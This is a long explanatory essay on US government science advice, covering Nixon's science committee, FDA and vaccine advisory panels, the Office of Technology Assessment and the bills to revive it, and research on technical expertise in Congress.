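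Nixon's side also had an argument that the scientists could not settle, which was that even a flawed missile defence could be useful in arms talks. In January 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, received another critical report from the committee's missile panel. His aide Laurence Lynn warned that a leak would help the opposition, and Kissinger wrote on the memo, "we must get PSAC out of strategy". He wanted funding to continue even if the system was flawed, partly because it would give him something to bargain with. Physicists have no special knowledge of what the Soviet Union would trade for a bad missile defence. The two countries signed a treaty limiting such systems in 1972, although the Soviets had their own reasons to want one. But Foster had told the senators that the equipment would work, not that it was a bargaining chip, so they were entitled to hear from people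 who could dispute his claim.

### The supersonic transport and the Garwin report

Kennedy committed the government in 1963 to developing a supersonic airliner. He said that insoluble technical problems, poor economics, or sonic booms that people would not put up with might justify changing or ending the project. By 1969 all three dangers looked real. Nixon ordered two reviews. The working panels of a committee of senior officials doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets, and thought a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable. A panel of outside experts under Garwin recommended canceling the government's contracts. Nixon went ahead with the project in September 1969, and the White House kept Garwin's report secret.

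Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had written that March that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and supported the president's decision. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport* rightly treats this as undignified, but DuBridge worked full-time on the president's staff, whereas Garwin was a part-time adviser with a job at IBM. After DuBridge mentioned the report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify, and he accepted.

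He told them that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the Federal Aviation Administration had written an easier one. He also gave them a comparison that newspapers repeated widely. The new aircraft would make 125 decibels of airport noise (on a scale adjusted for how loud people find a sound), while the limit for new jumbo jets was 108. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so one supersonic aircraft would equal

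10^((125 − 108)/10) = 10^1.7 ≈ 50

jumbo jets taking off together. A senator who had never heard of the scale could understand fifty jumbo jets.

The Senate voted 52 to 41 against the funding in December 1970, and both houses ended the project the following March. The report played no part in these decisions. The executive director of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had sued for a copy, and on 13 April 1971, after the project had ended, an appeals court held in his favour that the White House science office was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) prints the letter with which the office released the report that August.

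Garwin's testimony helped, but he was one of many opponents. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard–MIT physics laboratory, ran a national campaign against the sonic boom in his spare time, using only public information. The economy was weak, the budget was tight, and the environment had become a major political issue. Expert evidence probably helped most by giving wavering members of Congress a respectable reason to change sides.

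### Serving one principal or several

Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, along with the science adviser's post and office, saying that the departments now had good scientists of their own. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller was blunter in a White House memorandum to Gerald Ford, *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus* (1975), writing that the science office, instead of advising the president, "often became his critic". Garwin thought the missile dispute probably contributed to the abolition, and that White House staff were also unhappy about his own testimony on the airliner.

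The rules on whether advisers could speak publicly had never been clear. Garwin recalled that members asked, through DuBridge, whether they should resign before testifying about missile defence. Nixon replied that they should stay, because Congress ought to hear their personal views. But Primack and von Hippel wrote that the administration asked members to keep their views on Safeguard confidential. Both accounts could be true if Nixon said one thing and his staff another. A former science adviser told The Harvard Crimson, in *Presidential Advisors*, that people considered it "bad taste" for even part-time advisers to join a public debate.

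There is a serious case for confidentiality, because a president who expects to read his advisers' doubts in the newspaper will ask fewer questions or choose more loyal advisers. Kissinger's note suggests how quickly that can happen. But Congress, which voted the money, was also a principal, and while the advice stayed secret, officials could describe it to Congress however they liked. Advisers therefore had to ask themselves whether the government wanted them to advise or, as Primack and von Hippel put it, to "legitimize". Resigning in protest would not have helped much, since the government would then have lost their advice.

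One solution is for Congress to have its own advisers, and in 1972 it founded the Office of Technology Assessment. Another is to publish the facts and keep the recommendation private. The appeals court in the Garwin case took a similar approach, holding that the government could withhold factual material only if it was "inextricably intertwined" with policy-making. Publishing the facts would give other principals most of what they need. For example, Congress did not need to know what Garwin had told Nixon to do if it could find out how loud the aircraft was.

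### Advisers who vote in public

The US Food and Drug Administration does nearly the opposite of what Nixon wanted. For some new drugs, it convenes a committee of outside doctors and statisticians, usually with someone to represent patients or consumers. The agency and the company publish their evidence beforehand and present it at an open meeting. The members vote simultaneously so that they do not sway one another, then each states and explains their vote aloud. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

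Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the recommendations of FDA advisory committees with the agency's actions from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its advisers 22% of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than they were, contrary to the usual picture of cautious outsiders restraining a permissive agency. The 78% agreement is harder to interpret. FDA staff write the questions and publish their own analysis before the vote, so the agency may have persuaded the committee rather than the reverse.

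The best-known departure from a panel's advice went the other way, toward approval. In November 2020 the FDA consulted a panel about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial had succeeded and an almost identical one had failed, and the FDA asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and nobody said yes. An FDA statistician had already set out similar doubts in the published papers. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not put that argument to the panel. Three panel members resigned after the approval.

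The FDA's theory about plaques was plausible. A similar drug, lecanemab, later modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, and in 2023 a panel voted 6–0 that it had a clinical benefit. But the 2020 panel was right about the evidence it reviewed.

Since 2007 the law has required the FDA either to consult a committee about a drug with a new active ingredient or to explain why it did not. The agency has increasingly chosen to explain, and its committee meetings on human drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then its chief drug regulator, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. That year the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, also held discussions with experts he had picked, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy, and these panels took no votes. Such a panel can still produce useful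 ideas, but it is unlikely to publicly challenge the person who chose it.

### Replacing the advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has more power than most advisers. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. When the agency adopts a recommendation, most private insurers have to pay for the vaccine. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for poor children.

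On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee, saying that conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp. An outsider can check such a claim without knowing any immunology. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues did so in the medical journal *JAMA* that August and found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

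Kennedy named eight replacements within two days, several of them known for criticising vaccines or Covid policy. One withdrew before the first meeting. Later that month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, although earlier reviews had found no good evidence that it was harmful. In December, with more new members, it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby. Susan Monarez, whom the administration had dismissed as head of the CDC in August, testified that Kennedy had told her to commit in advance to approving the committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this.

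Nixon had no reason to take over his science committee, because its advice had no legal effect and he could ignore it, as he did for years before abolishing it. The vaccine committee's votes decided who paid for which vaccines, so a secretary who wanted different results had a strong reason to take it over. Giving advisers more power without protecting their seats may only give officials more reason to replace them.

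### Who advises the White House on AI

The current successor to Nixon's committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a former executive at the AI data company Scale AI, co-chair it. In March 2026 Donald Trump named thirteen members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies design AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google, whose companies train frontier models. The members also included Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds data centres for AI, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, had the strongest background in academic research and had also co-founded a quantum computing company.

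*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article's suggestion that he was using his position to benefit himself.

Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Evans and Matthews (2024), in *Public advocates, private advisors*, point out that in practice the president has great freedom to decide what balance means. They distinguish between the substantive work of the president's science council and its symbolic use, in which well-known names lend support to decisions the president has already made. They found that earlier versions of the council served both purposes, depending on the president. Its full meetings are normally open to the public, but much of the drafting happens in working groups that face less scrutiny.

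Eisenhower's advisers had interests as well. James Fisk was a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, which later helped design the Army's missile defence. But most members came from universities, and an end to nuclear testing would not have made them rich. Eisenhower said near the end of his life that the scientists had seemed to be there "to help the country and not to help themselves". The members of the 2026 council know a great deal about AI, and a president could learn much from them about chips or power supplies, but he should ask someone else whether to slow down the companies they run.

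### Whether advice without power is a check

The cases so far support a sceptical view of advisory committees. Johnson went ahead with missile defence even though almost every senior science adviser of his time told him they opposed it. Nixon approved the airliner after two unfavourable reviews. The FDA approved aducanumab although no committee member voted in its favour on the main question. None of these committees could stop the decision, so they were not checks if a check must have that power.

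The reply is that published advice helps other institutions that do have power. After the FDA approved aducanumab, the Cleveland Clinic and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York declined to give it to patients. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Medicare made its own assessment, but the panel had already described the weaknesses in the evidence publicly. Few patients took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

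Something similar happened with vaccines. Kennedy could dismiss the advisers, but decades of published work remained available. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own recommendations, and several western states formed an alliance to issue theirs. The main insurers' association promised that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine the government had recommended as of 1 September 2025.

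Publication does not always have this effect. In 1969 Representative Henry Reuss obtained the officials' review of the supersonic airliner, including their doubts about it, but Congress still funded the project that year by about the same wide margin as before. Both of Washington State's senators championed the aircraft, which Boeing would build there, and their committee posts let them reward or punish colleagues. The facts began to influence Congress only after campaigners had made voting for the project politically risky.

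An AI committee whose members had no stake in the industry would also need access to models and test results. Garwin's colleagues could read secret military studies, and the FDA's advisers see trial results because no company can sell a new drug in the United States without submitting them. The EU's AI Act partly provides for such access by letting its scientific panel ask the Commission to demand information from developers. The White House council has no such power, and its members from Google and Meta have little reason to share their companies' test results with competitors on the council.

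## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995, and the attempts to revive it

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that studied science and technology for the US Congress. Congress founded it in 1972, mainly because members were tired of depending on the president's experts. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963, "We have to take a great deal on faith. We are not scientists". The same year, Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees often got their advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes both men.

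Republicans had the same complaint. Charles Mosher of Ohio said in 1966 that it had been "a revelation" to watch Weston Vivian, a colleague with a doctorate in engineering, question expert witnesses. But Vivian was an exception, and he lost his seat that year.

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a science subcommittee, had a more ambitious plan for an agency that would warn Congress early about the harmful effects of new technologies. His subcommittee called this work technology assessment, the structured study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options. Some industry leaders suspected it was disguised regulation, and critics called it "technology harassment". The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes another objection, from the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted a fiasco because he thought nobody could know a technology's long-term effects.

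According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, the sponsors responded by presenting the office as a source of information. Members who feared losing power still resisted the bill. The draft gave legislators only four of the eleven seats on the governing board, and Jack Brooks of Texas warned that the president would in effect control the other seven. The House gave every voting seat to legislators and passed the bill by 256 to 118.

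### How the office worked

The final law created a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. The board hired the director. A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board.

Congress added an advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of its own research service and audit office, but the board gave the council little to do. OTA began its first study because Senator Edward Kennedy had heard drug manufacturers and government experts contradict each other about generic drugs. The council was not due to meet for another month, so the board approved the study without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned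 in 1975.

A full assessment could take 18 months or more. Staff and contractors did the research, while a panel of specialists and interested parties criticised the plan and the drafts. OTA deliberately put people who disagreed on the same panel, and they did not have to approve the result. Other experts then reviewed it. The published report set out several policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, but did not recommend any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in 2006 that this suited Congress because many members want a trustworthy account of their choices without being told what to do.

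This process eased the problem of choosing between two experts. A legislator at a hearing has a few minutes with each witness, whereas OTA's staff had months to find out where experts disagreed and why. The legislator still had to trust the staff, but could check whether both sides accepted their account. Agreement between people with opposed interests is better evidence than agreement between allies, and a layperson can see whether opponents agree. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York who had served on OTA's board, wrote in *In Memoriam* (1995) that OTA took pride in reports that both sides of a debate cited, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement.

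OTA's reports still involved value judgements, even though they left out recommendations. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's methods, pointed out that somebody had to decide which effects to study and which options to list. A balanced panel could at most make it harder for a one-sided choice to go unchallenged.

OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress limited the office to 143 employees, and contractors brought the total closer to 200. In some years as many as 1,500 outsiders helped. OTA published nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Some remained useful for years. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety. This partly answers Drucker, since a study can identify a danger without predicting when an accident will happen, though the 1975 warning did not prevent the spill.

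### How it became neutral

OTA was not neutral at first. Board members placed their own aides in the agency. By 1977 Daddario, its first director, had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chairman had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Kennedy of taking the office over. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman, who directs policy work there, describes how OTA became more neutral. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, kept out of partisan fights.

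Gibbons's predecessor, Russell Peterson, was a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist. He drew up his own list of priorities and wanted more freedom from Congress, but lasted little more than a year. Gibbons instead surveyed committees on what they needed, and stayed for 14 years.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber gave the best-known explanation of the change. An adviser who answers to one person gains by supporting that person's policies, as presidential science advisers had found. But rival committees asked for OTA's studies, both parties governed it, and any of them could attack its budget. Taking sides would have pleased some and made enemies of others, who might be in charge after the next election. Neutrality was therefore OTA's best way to survive, whatever its staff privately believed.

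Bimber's explanation is attractive because it does not assume that the staff were unusually virtuous. But OTA already had an equally divided board when it was in trouble in 1977, so a balanced structure was not enough. The office also needed a crisis and a director who learned from it.

### The missile-defence paper of 1984

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. OTA commissioned a background paper on its most futuristic part, the use of lasers and particle beams in space to destroy missiles soon after launch. Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who had worked in the Pentagon and later became secretary of defense, wrote the paper. He had access to classified studies.

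Part of the difficulty was that such weapons have to hit a missile while its engines are burning, and the attacker can shorten that time by building missiles that burn faster. If a satellite needs two seconds for each missile, it can destroy 150 missiles that burn for 300 seconds but only 30 that burn for 60 seconds, so the defender needs five times as many satellites within range. Satellites also circle the Earth, so most of them will be out of range at any given moment. If one in ten is within range, the defender has to put ten into orbit for every extra one it needs within range.

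OTA published the paper in April 1984. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said it contained technical errors, and the administration charged that it revealed secrets. Kunkle writes that these charges did not hold up.

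Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, and he refused the Pentagon's request. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three were "unsympathetic to strategic defense" and that OTA had put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. It was reasonable to complain that Gibbons had chosen the reviewers of his own office's work. But Carter's main conclusion has stood up well. By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first system that would stop only part of a Soviet attack, and the United States never built the shield Reagan had described.

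The paper's effect on Congress is harder to establish. Congress kept funding the programme, though it usually provided much less than Reagan wanted, and many scientists outside OTA were giving Congress similar warnings. OTA had at least shown that it could publish an unwelcome finding. The Pentagon didn't control OTA's budget or its director's job, whereas Lee DuBridge had felt obliged to defend Nixon's supersonic airliner because he worked for Nixon.

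Kunkle thinks OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after this, but it published two longer and equally sceptical reports on missile defence, in 1985 and 1988. The second warned that the software might fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in war. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted", while the Associated Press called the office a "nonpartisan player" in a headline the same year.

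### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress itself. In 1995 the House did not appoint its members to OTA's board. That summer Houghton proposed moving OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service with a budget of about $15 million, a cut of nearly a third. The House adopted the transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service. The final law provided money only to close the office, which shut on 29 September.

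The official reasons for closing OTA were cost and duplication. Members who planned to cut other budgets needed to show that they had cut their own, which explains the timing. But OTA accounted for less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so cost does not explain why they chose it.

Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, argued that the research service and Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Later events count against his argument. The auditors did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, seven years after the closure. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level.

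Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee when OTA closed, said in 2001 that its reports too often came well after Congress had decided. Some did come late, but OTA had also been slow before 1995. Its staff also testified to committees, more than once a week in busy periods. A study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, according to Houghton's farewell tribute, which focuses on OTA's successes.

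Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. Donald Lambro, a conservative journalist, wrote in 1980 that its studies reflected Kennedy's views, and Helms's attack suggests that the missile defence reports strengthened this impression. OTA probably lost some defenders as a result. Still, Packard did not rely on the charge of bias, and the Heritage Foundation praised the office's independence and quality controls even in its 1984 critique.

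Erica Goldman thinks OTA closed because too few members used it. OTA's rules support her view, since ordinary members could not request a study, and only 31 legislators ever served on the board. House Republicans chaired no committees between January 1955 and January 1995, so until OTA's last few months they could get a study only through a Democratic chair or the board. Many of the Republicans who voted in 1995 had just arrived in Congress and had no experience of the office.

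Others have blamed the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, writes that a conservative wave Gingrich led helped kill the office. Gingrich moved power from committees to the party leadership. He chose some chairs over more senior colleagues, and the new House rules limited chairs to six years and cut committee staff by about a third. OTA existed to serve committees, and on Bimber's reasoning a legislature run by its party leaders has less use for an adviser that keeps everybody content. But the Senate, which Gingrich did not run, also agreed to the closure, and Congress kept its research service, its auditors and its budget office, which all gave committees independent information.

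When Congress was looking for something to cut, it seems to have picked OTA mainly because so few members used it. The other complaints mattered largely because few members had a personal reason to answer them.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard developed a test that helps explain why an office with such a good reputation had so few supporters. They argued that scientific advice influences decisions only if its users find it salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on a decision the user has to make and arrives in time. Credible advice is technically sound. Legitimate advice comes from a process that people on different sides consider fair. In 2003 they found that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weakened the others.

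Outside review made OTA's reports more credible, and panels of people with opposing views made them more legitimate, but both took time. The office was salient to some committee chairs, but much less so to the hundreds of members who had to vote on its budget. Houghton counted 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees that used OTA each year, out of the more than 200 that Congress then had. Goldman therefore goes too far in saying that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

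Houghton, Helms and the Heritage Foundation also disagreed about the OTA's legitimacy. An adviser can follow a fair process and still look partisan to people who dislike its conclusions, and accurate advice will favour one party's policy if the facts about a technology do.

### What replaced it

The auditors, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, gradually took over part of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress let them spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. They studied the use of fingerprints, facial recognition and similar technologies at the border, with advice from 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. They had produced only 16 such assessments by April 2020.

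In January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people, and later said it might grow to 140. By 2021 the team had roughly doubled. In June 2023 GAO published a two-page explanation of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and longer studies followed. GAO's analysts were competent to judge figures on how much energy and water AI systems used, but in April 2025 GAO reported that AI companies were generally not disclosing the details.

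In 1972 Mosher argued against giving this work to auditors, telling the House that GAO examined things "after the water is over the dam", whereas technology assessment has to come earlier. In a 2019 study ordered by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration accepted that GAO should have the job but told it to adapt its methods. The Academy also recommended a congressional science and technology adviser, whose office would watch for coming developments and help committees recruit specialists. More reports would help little if nobody on a committee's staff had the time or knowledge to apply them.

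The academy did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, later said he would not call it a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to do it. U.S. Representative Mark Takano (2023), a California Democrat, and several colleagues wrote that strengthening GAO and the research service had not filled the gaps the academy found. By the summer of 2026, Congress had not created the adviser's office, and a federal commission on biotechnology (NSCEB) was seeking sponsors for two draft bills. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the office, and NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would establish GAO's technology team in law.

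Several European parliaments copied OTA and kept their versions after the original closed. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had one since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and members from all the parliamentary parties agree on what it should study. The office published a long background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released the system and two months before GAO published its two-page document. The paper explained how such models generate text and why they state falsehoods fluently, and discussed their possible effects on schools and journalism. The Bundestag's research committee held a public discussion of it that month.

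The German example suggests that such an office can work quickly when it draws on existing research. The paper may not have changed any law, since most of the rules for AI companies in Germany come from the European Union. European offices can lose their government funding too, as Denmark's Board of Technology did in 2012. The board carried on as a private foundation.

### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

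Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could bring the office back by funding it again. The House tried this in 2019 with $6 million, but the Senate did not agree. Takano has also sponsored several bills to update the law, none of which became law. According to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Center for Study of Responsive Law, 51 representatives, including the Republican Elise Stefanik, co-sponsored one of these bills, but only eleven, all Democrats, co-sponsored the 2023 version.

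Frontier AI renewed interest in reviving the OTA. Kate Kohn writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that AI companies' lobbyists were offering members ready-made bills. One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. To judge that clause, a member would need to know which dangers anyone can foresee before a model's release, and whether they would ever look imminent. Members risked taking advice on such questions from the companies they were supposed to regulate, much as Bartlett had complained about taking it from the scientists who would spend the money.

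On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. Its other main sponsors were three Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI. Legislators with technical training are still laypeople in most of the fields they vote on. Sean Casten, one of the three Democrats, ran energy companies before entering Congress. He says in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that he can evaluate energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or genetics.

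*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill would rename the office and require it to answer questions within two weeks. This addresses the complaint that OTA was too slow. Two weeks is enough time to explain how a model works or what published tests have found, but not to assemble a panel with opposing views and send a draft out for review. Quick answers would therefore be more salient than OTA's reports but less credible on difficult questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says the office would also carry out longer assessments.

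Quick answers could easily crowd those assessments out. If the office has 30 analysts and each answer takes one of them a week, they can answer 1,500 questions in a 50-week working year. That is fewer than three for each of the 535 members of Congress, and it leaves no time for anything else.

Who can request an assessment could matter as much as the deadline, because a two-week deadline would win fewer supporters if only committee chairs could use it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), the previous version of the bill, would have let any member request an assessment. It also would have required the office to accept equal numbers of requests from each party as far as practicable, and let staff help members informally without the board's review. Those clauses addressed OTA's shortage of users and its reputation for bias.

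The 2026 bill would also let scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups join the staff for up to a year. Unlike the contractors OTA relied on for specialised knowledge, they would be on hand to answer members' follow-up questions. AI changes quickly, so recent experience at a frontier developer would be valuable, but an engineer who expects to return to the company in a few months has a reason not to embarrass it. Many of OTA's assessments took more than a year, so the office would still need permanent staff to run long studies and check the visitors' work.

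Another provision would have the office coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which addresses the old complaint that OTA duplicated their work. The office would also report on scientific and technological trends "of national importance". This would restore some of the early warning Daddario wanted, which OTA's first board had largely given up in favour of requests from committees.

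The bill does not specify any funding, so it does nothing to prevent another defunding like the one that closed OTA. In *Member Day Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, Takano (2024) made the most recent request, asking the House for $6 million. In 2019 prices, OTA's budget started at $8.6 million and was $33.4 million in its last full year. Takano's $6 million might pay for the 30 analysts in the example above, but it would not pay for much of the outside review and argument between opponents that made OTA's reports credible.

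The sponsors introduced the bill with about two months left to pass it. No vote had been reported by early December. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A new office would also need information that frontier developers do not publish. The 1972 law requires federal agencies, but not companies, to give OTA the information it requests. It allows the board to issue subpoenas by majority vote and forbids the office to run its own laboratories or test facilities. The 2023 bill did not change either rule. The office could pay outside specialists to examine a model, but if the developer refused access, it would have to ask the board for a subpoena. The board would have six Republicans and six Democrats, so a majority would require at least one vote from each party. A director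 who had learned from Gibbons to stay out of partisan fights might hesitate to ask.

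## What studies show about technical knowledge in Congress

When the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress lost about 200 employees and contractors who studied technology. In the same year, the House cut several hundred jobs on its committees, where staff can follow one subject for years. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 1,947 House committee employees in 1994, 1,258 in 1995 and 1,170 in 2023. The House seems to keep no official tally, so Petersen counted names in its telephone directories. Small changes in these counts are therefore unreliable, but a 35% fall in one year is far too large to be a counting error.

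### Staff, pay and training

The agencies that advise Congress shrank too. Graves and Schuman (2020) report in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the Government Accountability Office lost 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and the Congressional Research Service lost 27%. The House Science Committee went from 92 employees in 1994 to 51 in 2016, while the staff of House leaders more than doubled. Members' own offices stayed about the same size but moved people out of policy work. The share of representatives' personal staff working in Washington fell from 62% in 1985 to 49% by 2005, and most of the others were helping constituents in the districts.

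Headcounts are a crude measure of knowledge, since forty lawyers might understand less about AI than one engineer. A committee might need only two or three good specialists to question a frontier developer, but Congress would have trouble hiring and keeping them. House legislative directors, who run a member's policy work, earned an average of about $89,600 in 2019, according to Quorum, which sells lobbying software. A frontier developer can pay an experienced engineer several times that. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, found that House aides left their jobs in 2021 at the highest rate in at least 20 years.

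Few members of Congress have technical training relevant to AI. The usual examples are Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, and Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who worked at the Fermilab particle accelerator. Don Beyer of Virginia, a former car dealer, began studying machine learning at university in his seventies. That is three of 535 members, though one trained member can have a large effect. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training often become their colleagues' trusted sources of scientific information.

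### Krehbiel's theory of committees

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained the committee system as a way for legislators to rely on each other's expertise. In *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), he argued that legislators usually know what results they want but not which bill will produce them. It would be wasteful for all 435 representatives to study every subject, so the House has committees specialise and share what they learn. In return, the House lets committees write bills and sometimes protects those bills from amendment. An older theory holds that committees exist to hand out benefits. On this view, members from farming districts join the Agriculture Committee to get subsidies, and let other committees do the same for their own districts.

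Krehbiel argues that a committee can inform the chamber only if the two want roughly the same thing. He and Thomas Gilligan showed this with models adapted from work by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Suppose the right strictness for a rule on AI testing is some number from 0 to 100. The committee knows the number, while the chamber thinks every number is equally likely. The chamber wants exactly the right strictness, but the committee wants a rule 10 points stricter. If the chamber believed exact reports, the committee would add 10 to the number it reported.

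The chamber can still believe a vaguer report. Say the committee reports only whether the number is below or above 30, and the chamber then picks the middle of that range, either 15 or 65. A committee that knows the number is exactly 30 would like a rule of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the number is lower it prefers 15, and if the number is higher it prefers 65, so its report is honest either way. For a committee that wants a rule b points stricter than the chamber does, the dividing line falls at

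50 − 2b

When b reaches 25, the line falls to zero. The committee would then answer "high" whatever it knew, so the chamber would learn nothing from the answer.

The theory therefore predicts that most committees will resemble the chamber. Krehbiel compared interest groups' ratings of members and found few unrepresentative committees. John Londregan and James Snyder used a different statistical method and found considerably more. Several leading members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came from states with nuclear laboratories or factories, so that committee fits the older theory at least as well as the newer one.

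Evidence on how legislators follow one another is more favourable to Krehbiel. Research publicised by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found that when legislators moved to a new committee, their colleagues began to follow their lead on that committee's subjects, as one would expect if members look for whoever is best informed.

The staff cuts are harder to explain with Krehbiel's theory, because a chamber that valued its committees' expertise would presumably pay for it. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress could fund its advisory agencies at any level it liked but did not seem to want to. Krehbiel published his book four years before the 1995 cuts, and it may describe the Congress of that time better than today's.

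### Whose research committees cite

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) found that congressional committees cite more research under Democratic control than under Republican control. If committees gather knowledge for the whole chamber, party control should make little difference to the research they collect. The paper tested something close to this by identifying the scientific papers cited in 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents, the earliest from 1995. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, its citations rose by an average of 196 in the next two-year Congress.

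The parties also cited different papers. Furnas and colleagues looked at papers that committees had cited at least twice, since a paper cited only once cannot have been cited by both parties. They calculated that both parties would have cited 58.7% of these papers if party made no difference, but found that both had cited only 31.1%. They found the same pattern among think tanks. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, a left-leaning institute cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-leaning one cited research almost entirely on employment. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both reports.

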